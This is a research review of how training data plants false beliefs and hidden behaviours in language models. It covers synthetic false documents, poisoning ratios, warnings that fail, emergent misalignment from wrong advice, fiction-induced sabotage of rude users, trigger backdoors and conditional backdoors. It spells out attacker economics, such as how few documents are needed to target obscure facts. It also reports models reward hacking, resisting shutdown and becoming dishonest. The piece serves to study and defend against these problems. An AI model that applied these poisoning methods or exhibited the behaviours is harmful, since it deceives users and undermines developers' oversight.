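The untrained model therefore tended to represent a false claim as false internally, but it could still go along with the claim. In a separate test on 80 claims, it acted on the claim in 30 percent of its answers, but it did so without mentioning the claim's source in only 8 percent. This supports the suspicion that the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment often went along with the false sentence without being persuaded by it.

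However, a low count doesn't prove belief. Training on tagged claims also lowered the count for false statements outside the tags, from 1.74 to just over 0.3, so some of the effect was a general weakening of the signal. The count also didn't predict which claims the document-trained model would defend. That model kept 47 percent of its claims after two rounds of objections, compared with 0.6 percent for the untrained model, but the claims it defended had about the same counts as the ones it gave up.

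Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further with a reward for using a claim without mentioning its source. The share of claims it defended rose to 55 percent, and it now defended claims with lower counts more often than those with higher counts. They acknowledge that the reward may have taught the model to stop naming the prompt without making it believe anything more deeply.

The internal measures don't always agree, either. Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probe usually classed a claim as true when a persuasive system prompt had introduced it, even though the model later abandoned the claim under pressure. Sutradhar and Roger gave an untrained model a bare sentence between tags and found signs that the model treated it as false. The two teams used different models and prompts, so the more persuasive text may have changed the internal signal. Alternatively, one of the tools may measure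 something other than belief.

### When true and false documents compete

SDF documents about a claim all present it as true, but real training data usually contains both a false claim and its correction. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what a model learns from such a mixture during continual pre-training, in which developers update an existing model with newer text. For each of 52 subjects, they paired a well-established fact with a plausible false alternative, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. They wrote both versions as news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of text, then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of the two.

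The poison ratio is the share of these documents that contain the false version. The rest contain the true version, so this study trained models on true and false claims in the same way, unlike the main SDF experiments.

| Share of documents with the false version | False answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract reports that more than 55 percent of answers were false at ratios from 50 to 100 percent, but in the detailed results, only ratios of 90 and 100 percent reached that level. At a ratio of 50 percent, most of the models gave false answers less than a third of the time.

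Another 25 to 35 percent of answers usually matched neither version. Among the answers that matched one of the two, roughly 7 to 14 percent were false when 10 percent of the documents were false, and 36 to 51 percent were false when half were. These shares are close to the proportions in the training data, as one would expect from a training objective that rewards matching frequencies.

When the true and false versions were equally common, the true answer did at least about as well as the false one, and perhaps better. But the models had already learned these facts in their original training, which gave the true answer an advantage, so the result is not evidence that true documents are more effective in themselves. It also fits Krestnikov's finding about consistent errors, since every false document on a subject gave the same wrong answer.

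Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts changed most, while specialised ones were more stable, which seems to conflict with the evidence that familiar facts are harder to displace. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. One of the least stable items asked for the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit back and forth, with "puck" as the true answer and "ball" as the false one. But a sample news story and a sample social media post with the false answer were both about street hockey, where players do use a ball. The models may have learned this answer easily because it was half true and fitted their earlier training.

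All the poisoned models that the team tested also did much worse on a test of commonsense reasoning, while training without false documents had only a modest effect. Early in training, a poisoned model could give a coherent justification for its false answer. After more than 1,000 steps, it still gave the answer, but its justifications broke down into loops and fragments. Such beliefs look shallower than the ones that SDF planted in larger models. The models also gave unclear answers more often to questions in Russian than to questions in English, while the SDF claims had carried over fully to other languages.

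### Whether surprising truths are easier to learn

True facts may have an advantage in training because independent accounts of a real event tend to agree on the details. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, consistency between documents was among the features that most increased models' belief in the claims. Someone who invents an event has to make the documents agree, but SDF does this by basing them all on the same description, so the advantage may be small against a careful attacker.

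Testing whether truth helps beyond this would require true and false claims that seemed equally unlikely to the model before training. None of the three teams compared how well models learn such claims, but Slocum and colleagues had suitable material. For the after-cutoff class, they chose real news events that tended to be surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted false versions in which the events hadn't happened. The false versions were often more plausible than the real ones. The team could have trained other models on the real events and on invented upheavals that seemed just as improbable.

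The 20 true claims they did plant were a control for the probes, to check that a probe wasn't just detecting generated text. They report no comparison of how deeply the model believed the true and false claims. Sutradhar and Roger wrote a true counterpart for every false claim and included some documents about true claims in training, so that the tags wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. They too give no separate figures for how well the model learned the true claims.

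Sutradhar and Roger measured a side effect that has the same problem. They asked models whether various real and invented things existed, including an invented mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8 percent of being real. The average rose to 34.3 percent across 25 models that each underwent SDF on a single false claim, and to 11.6 percent for the model trained on many tagged claims. Confidence in real things hardly changed. Learning false claims may make a model more credulous about other inventions, but training on true documents about obscure minerals and forgotten treaties might also teach it that unfamiliar names usually refer to something real. Nobody ran that control.

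### How much false text an attacker would need

The models in *Layer of Truth* trained only on documents about the 52 subjects, so a poison ratio of 50 percent does not mean that half of a normal training collection was false. An attacker who publishes false pages on the web would have to compete with all the other text that developers collect.

Two proportions matter here. Suppose a collection has $N$ documents, of which $n$ give the true version of some fact, and an attacker adds $m$ documents with the false version. The false shares of the documents on that fact and of the whole collection are

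$$\frac{m}{m+n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{m}{N+m}.$$

In a hypothetical collection of a billion documents, 20 mention an obscure fact and a million give the capital of France. The attacker can reach a ratio of 50 percent on the obscure fact by adding 20 documents, or 0.000002 percent of the collection. Reaching the same ratio for the capital of France takes another million, or about 0.1 percent. Obscure subjects are therefore much easier to target in training data, as they are in search results.

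Even as many false documents as true ones might not be enough to change a model's answer. Churina and colleagues saw a shift after about 1,000 training steps when all the documents were false. They estimate this at roughly 100,000 tokens, although their settings allow for up to a million. That is little text, but the model saw it with no other text in between. In ordinary training, 20 false documents would be scattered among a billion others, and the model might learn nothing lasting from them.

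The SDF experiments were just as concentrated. Slocum and colleagues added their 20 million tokens after the model's original training, in a mixture where half of the documents supported a single claim. Those tokens would make up only 0.0002 percent of a training collection of 10 trillion tokens. Someone who supplies a company with a dataset for further training could arrange such a concentrated mixture, but posting pages on the web would not be enough.

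Plausibility could also help an attacker before training begins. Churina and colleagues point out that developers' filters screen for content such as spam and toxic language and aren't designed to catch a believable statement that contradicts an established fact. A false document that reads like an ordinary article is more likely to stay in the training data, even if the model would have learned the same claim from a much less convincing document.

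## Training data that is truthful, fictional or meaningless and still does harm

The documents used to plant a false belief through SDF all treat the claim as true. Adding a warning that the claim is false would make each document accurate as a whole, and a careful human reader would reject the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that such warnings made little difference for most classes of claim. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) then tried much more insistent warnings in *Negation Neglect*.

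### Documents that call a claim false

The team invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python. They generated varied documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences at the start and end of every document saying that its content was false and that nobody should believe it. In a stronger version, they also put a warning immediately before and after each sentence that mentioned the claim.

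For each claim, the team trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba, and asked it 50 questions. Some of the questions tested whether the model would stand by the claim or was only repeating it.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
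| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The warnings reduced a rise of about 90 points by less than 4, and the stronger version gave a similar result. When the warnings were in its prompt instead, the model mostly rejected the claims. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model also came to believe claims that were labelled false in their training documents.

Four other labels also failed when the team tested them on the smaller Qwen model. One marked the claim as fictional, and another gave it a 3 percent chance of being true. Belief rose from 12.0 percent to more than 97 percent with all four.

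Corrections helped more. Belief fell to 39.9 percent when the added text also included what really happened, for example that Noah Lyles won the race. Belief was still highest for the more plausible claims, which fit better with the model's prior knowledge.

The most effective change was to put the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". When the team generated new documents that described a claim as a myth in this way, belief was 0 percent for one of the two claims tested and 7 percent for the other, which was that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, worked as a dentist. The trained model denied the dentist claim in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. Belief dropped to 1.6 percent when the team repeated the training without teaching the model to predict words about dentistry. The model had apparently learned to associate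 the name with the word, which made the word more likely to appear without making the model accept the claim.

A document with warnings is accurate as a whole but contains many false sentences about Sheeran, whereas every sentence is true in a document that says he did not win. The experiment therefore shows that warning that a sentence is false does little to cancel the sentence's effect in training. It doesn't show that truth is irrelevant in training.

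A test with real misinformation fits this pattern. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on Facebook posts which falsely said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The model claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected versions and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The corrected versions changed the claims themselves rather than just labelling them false. Results after the false posts varied widely between training runs, from 2 to 8 of 12 answers.

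Tian and Rizoiu also varied the number and the wording separately. Models trained on posts with the misleading wording about arrests claimed there had been arson arrests, even when the posts gave the correct figure of 24. Police really had charged 24 people, so the altered posts may have been close to the truth, which weakens this evidence. But it still shows that a model can learn a story separately from the number in it. Models trained on the original posts also kept asserting the arrests after they stopped giving the inflated figure.

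### Explanations and objections

A model trained on a document with warnings still has to predict the sentence saying that Sheeran won. It could learn to make that sentence likely only after a warning, or to make it likely in general. Either would lower its loss on the training documents.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the narrower rule. They trained the smaller Qwen model on heavily annotated documents about a false claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015, together with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model's loss on unseen documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the questions, so it could predict the documents just as well while rejecting the claim. When the team continued training without the questions, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly.

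The team concludes that models have an inductive bias, a built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, towards representing such claims as true. This describes the result more than it explains it, and the team leaves the origin of the bias to later work. One clue comes from an unpublished test in which the team put a paragraph describing the claim in the prompt before each document, without training the model to predict that paragraph. The model's belief in the claim did not rise at all. Perhaps the model could predict the document from the paragraph and did not have to store the claim in its weights.

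Some readers have suggested that the model's response might be rational, because thousands of documents denying that a singer won an Olympic race could be a sign that many people believe he did. But that reasoning would apply equally to "the following is false" and "he did not win", and the model believed the claim only after training on the first. It also doesn't explain why the same model rejected the claim when the documents were in its prompt.

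A more serious objection is that if models always ignored labels, ordinary training would make them think Harry Potter is real. The probable reason they don't is that their original training data also contains many documents that plainly describe him as a character in books and films. The team recalls an unpublished test in which half the documents asserted a claim, half denied it within the sentence, and belief in the more egregious claims ended near zero. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about a single claim removes most of this competing evidence. Critics have also asked whether the effect depends on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The result held across several sizes of LoRA, but the team didn't test training the whole model.

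Models can sometimes recognise fiction that isn't labelled. In another informal run, the researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often brought up the earthquake in its reasoning, then dismissed it as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. A claim about a singer and a race has no well-known fictional source that a model could trace it to.

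Retracted scientific papers may be a naturally occurring example of the same problem. Journals often leave the text of these papers in place and add a notice at the top, similar to the warnings in the experiment. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, an open collection of scientific texts for training models, and estimated that the collection contained about a third of them.

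Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. In 82 to 88 percent of cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted. They called a sound paper retracted only 28 times in 34,070, so "not retracted" seems to be close to a default answer. Neither study shows that retraction notices were in the training data and had no effect, because the data may contain a copy of a paper from before its retraction. Mayne and colleagues considered an experiment on retracted papers and set it aside for reasons like this. In their rough early tests, models repeated a retracted paper's findings but, when asked about the paper itself, answered that it had been retracted.

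### True statements with side effects

Training data can plant either a belief or a behaviour in a model. Because a belief can be true or false, an experimenter can compare it with its opposite. This doesn't apply to a behaviour such as answering in German or turning hostile when a certain word appears, which has no truth value, and the training examples that produce it need not contain any claim about it.

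*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which an assistant, asked to name a bird, replies with one of 208 genuine names from Audubon's *Birds of America* that have since gone out of use. After training on these names, GPT-4.1 behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in contexts beyond naming birds. No example mentions a date, but a speaker who uses only these names is most likely to be from that period.

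In the same work, Betley and colleagues reported that individually harmless biographical facts can also shift a model's persona. They use the term "inductive backdoor" for a trigger and behaviour that a model learns by generalising from its training examples instead of memorising them.

Biographical facts can have a similar effect in a prompt, without any training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) placed up to 32 facts about a historical figure before a question. With 32 facts about a benign figure, the model adopted that figure's identity 97 percent of the time, though its answers stayed largely well behaved. The researchers then trained the model on prompts containing facts about Hitler, teaching it to answer as it would have without them. Afterward, it adopted none of the 44 identities tested, 43 of which had not appeared in that training. The model had learned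 to ignore biographical context in general, whether or not the person was dangerous.

True statements can also do damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on a thousand statements per country that gave either the true capital or a false one, such as Berlin for France. Both versions had the same sentence patterns, order and number of statements. After training on the false version, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct questions, on average.

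After smaller experiments on capitals and on a medical fact about the spleen, the team gave one of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Subject of training | Loss after true statements | Loss after false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4.1 points | 4.4 points |
| Spleen | 7.8 points | 8.0 points |

Nearly all of the loss came from the training itself, probably because the model forgot other things while it was trained on a narrow set of sentences. Without the true version for comparison, a researcher would have blamed the falsehoods. Churina and colleagues saw a much larger gap on commonsense reasoning, so the result may depend on the model, the mixture or the test.

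False training did additional harm when a decision depended on the altered facts. In a game, a fixed program asked the model yes-or-no questions and used the answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. Accuracy was 3.3 to 26.4 points lower after false training than after true training. The program chose the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 points more often, even though the models nearly always preferred that capital in direct questions. Further training on the true facts restored the direct answers but not the decisions.

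### Correct and incorrect advice

The clearest comparison between true and false training data concerns their effect on a model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues had found earlier in 2025 that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on code with security flaws, which they call emergent misalignment. Insecure code isn't a false statement, so that result is little evidence about the effect of false data. OpenAI researchers therefore tried training on advice that could be right or wrong.

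For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. It also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor, while a subtly wrong one had more technical detail and an error that was harder to notice.

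The team then trained copies of GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

Both kinds of wrong advice produced misalignment in every area, but correct advice did not. The questions, format and author were the same, so this is good evidence that the correctness of training data can matter a lot. It also rules out the idea that narrow training on any advice would have the same effect.

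Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. More believable falsehoods may therefore do more harm, but the scoring could explain some of the difference. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the graders classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples. Models trained on subtle errors were, however, less likely to recommend illegal acts than those trained on obvious errors.

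Wrong answers had an effect even when they were only part of the data. In mixtures of correct and subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the answers were wrong. For code, it took 75 percent. These are the lowest proportions at which the team saw an effect, and lower ones are not necessarily safe. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret, the team found an earlier sign in a component that responds strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity rose substantially with only 5 percent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Artificially increasing the component made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the trained models.

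Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in its original training, including malicious ones. A model predicts wrong advice more easily when it imitates a malicious character, so training on that advice strengthens the character and its other habits. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggested that a model may learn truthful sources as a group with shared features.

If this is right, the falsehood matters because of what it implies about the speaker. An adviser who gives bad answers to thousands of people may be malicious, but a wrong baking temperature in an encyclopedia article does not suggest malice. A direct test would train one model on bad advice and another on encyclopedia articles with the same errors, then compare their behaviour on unrelated questions.

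Correct data also reversed the damage. Wang and colleagues trained a model on secure code after insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 training steps, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, left 0.5 percent misaligned. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so the advice seems to have suppressed the broader misalignment without undoing the effect of the insecure code on how the model writes code.

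*Negation Neglect* tested whether warnings would prevent this kind of harm. The team trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a preface saying that the model should not produce such responses. Qwen3-30B-A3B became misaligned about as often as when trained without the preface. This did not always happen with other models, so the result is less general than the one for factual claims.

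Results with other open models vary widely. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95 percent of the time before training, and misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed each set of bad advice with as much ordinary chat data, and only one of six trained models showed significant misalignment, at 18 percent. Ordinary data can therefore dilute the effect of bad advice, at least when the two look different.

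*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a developer who finds bad answers should delete them or replace them with correct answers to the same questions. Its design compares the two, so that any benefit of the correct answers would show up separately from the benefit of removing the errors.

### Stories about people

Fiction isn't presented as true, but it can show how a certain kind of person behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether an AI assistant would pick up such behaviour from stories with no AI in them. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In most, both people are polite and the advice is good, but in some the person asking becomes insulting halfway through, and the adviser responds with subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone.

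The team then had another model hold ordinary conversations with the trained assistant about subjects such as medicine, money and home safety. None of the conversations repeated a scenario from the stories. In half of the tests, the simulated user insulted the assistant partway through. The assistant gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9 percent of the time when its training data contained no sabotage stories, and 16 percent of the time when it contained 100 of them, or 1.7 percent of the data. It never gave harmful advice to polite users, so a test with only polite users would have missed the problem.

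These stories contain harmful advice, so the result could be another case of learning from bad answers. A second experiment removed that possibility by using conversations in which the adviser gave good advice and changing only the narration around the dialogue. In one version, the adviser's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets and a liking for emotional support. In another, it suggested the reverse. After training on the first version, Kimi K2.6 was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task when offered a choice, even though nobody in the stories had stated the preference or refused a task.

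The assistant copied some characters more than others. When helpful characters talked about bees after a certain cue and dismissive ones talked about crows, the assistant was more likely to talk about bees. The pattern reversed when a system prompt gave the model an unhelpful persona. A model takes on traits from characters who resemble the one it is playing, which the researchers call the affinity effect.

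The assistant also learned more from characters connected with elite universities than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones. The team concludes that the model represents its assistant character as similar to people from elite universities. It doubts that source credibility explains the difference, because Slocum and colleagues found that credibility had little effect on planted beliefs.

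In each training example, a user asked for a story and the assistant supplied one, so the text was recognisable as fiction. Training on it still changed the model's behaviour in real conversations. The experiment doesn't include true accounts of the same events, but such accounts could use exactly the same words.

### Triggers, gibberish and harmless answers

Some harmful training text doesn't describe any behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied a backdoor that makes a model produce nonsense whenever a trigger phrase appears. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then a string of random tokens.

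The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for gibberish. The text was visibly degraded once perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

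The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the smallest and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Whether the attack succeeded depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. The same was true in smaller experiments with a trigger that switches a model's output from English to German and one that makes a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests.

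A false claim about the capital of France is contradicted by all the documents that give the true answer, but a trigger that nobody else uses appears only in the poisoned documents, so nothing else in the collection counteracts them, however large it is. Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for the nearly constant number. It also means that their figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how many an attacker would need to change a well-known fact.

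These random tokens are implausible in all three senses, like the nonsense strings that can change a model's behaviour through its input. Text therefore does not have to be plausible to plant a behaviour during training either, although a developer's filters might remove such obvious nonsense beforehand.

Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. Anthropic, which took part in the research, notes that the result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors that affect the actions of AI agents. These survived the usual later stages of training on clean data and were more effective in larger models. They required poisoning 0.1 percent of the training tokens, a far larger share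 than the gibberish attack needed.

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* that poisoned training data made up of harmless questions and harmless answers can install a backdoor that weakens a model's safeguards, even after a safety filter has screened the data.

### Judging examples one at a time

Developers can't always prevent this harm by checking each training example and removing the bad ones, because Clarke and colleagues found a case in which the effect of an example depends on the others. They told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

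The team then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the original lists did not have this effect, so the clean data must have made the difference. When the team kept the total at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30 percent of them were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

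The bird names also had this effect. Trained on 600 old names given to Michael, Qwen3-8B answered him like someone from the 19th century 8.1 percent of the time. The figure rose to 71.9 percent when the team added modern names given to other users. Both the old and modern names came from Audubon's book, so checking them for accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

A third experiment trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task well. The prompt in each example openly asked for reward hacking, a technique meant to keep the behavior from spreading to other situations. The model gave misaligned answers to other questions under that prompt 6.7 percent of the time when it was trained on these examples alone. When 80 percent of the training examples were clean ones with a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7 percent under the reward-hacking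 prompt but did not rise under the normal one.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model, and a simplified version shows the idea. Let $t$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. For a training example, the model predicts how strongly the trait should appear as

$$\hat y = s\,a + t\,b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights on the task and the trigger, and $s$ is how prominent the task is compared with the trigger. In every poisoned example, $t$ is 1 and the trait is fully present, so any weights with $sa + b = 1$ fit the data. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, favours the smallest pair that fits, which is

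$$a = \frac{s}{s^2+1}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{s^2+1}.$$

When $s = 3$, $b = 0.1$, so the trait hardly appears on an unrelated question, where only the trigger is present. Adding clean examples, which have the same task but neither the trigger nor the trait, requires $sa = 0$. The only weights that fit both kinds of example are then $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the trigger alone produces the full trait.

With a stronger penalty $\lambda$, the change is more gradual. If there are $n$ poisoned examples and an unlimited supply of clean ones, $b$ approaches $n/(n+\lambda)$, which stays low when $n$ is small. A test on the small model Gemma-3-4b is consistent with this. With the total amount of data held the same, the 19th-century persona appeared 77.3 percent of the time with 600 poisoned examples and 7.7 percent of the time with 100.

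The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. Unrelated instructions and answers weakened the backdoor but didn't always remove it. This is consistent with the mild results in *Activation Oracles*, where the added data was ordinary chat. Clean lists weren't always necessary, though. In one run with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, Gemma answered in German 74.0 percent of the time.

People are poor at predicting what a dataset will teach a model, even when they read all of it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic traced increased dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to a dataset on business skills. They built a system that searches for ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects on a small model. They collected 6,575 such datasets, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown or recommending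 self-harm.

Machine-learning researchers read 64 of the datasets and predicted a behaviour that each would induce. They were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time. People might do better on typical training data, because the system had searched for data with unpredictable effects. Ye and colleagues also selected the datasets for looking natural rather than for accuracy, and they report no comparison between true and false ones.
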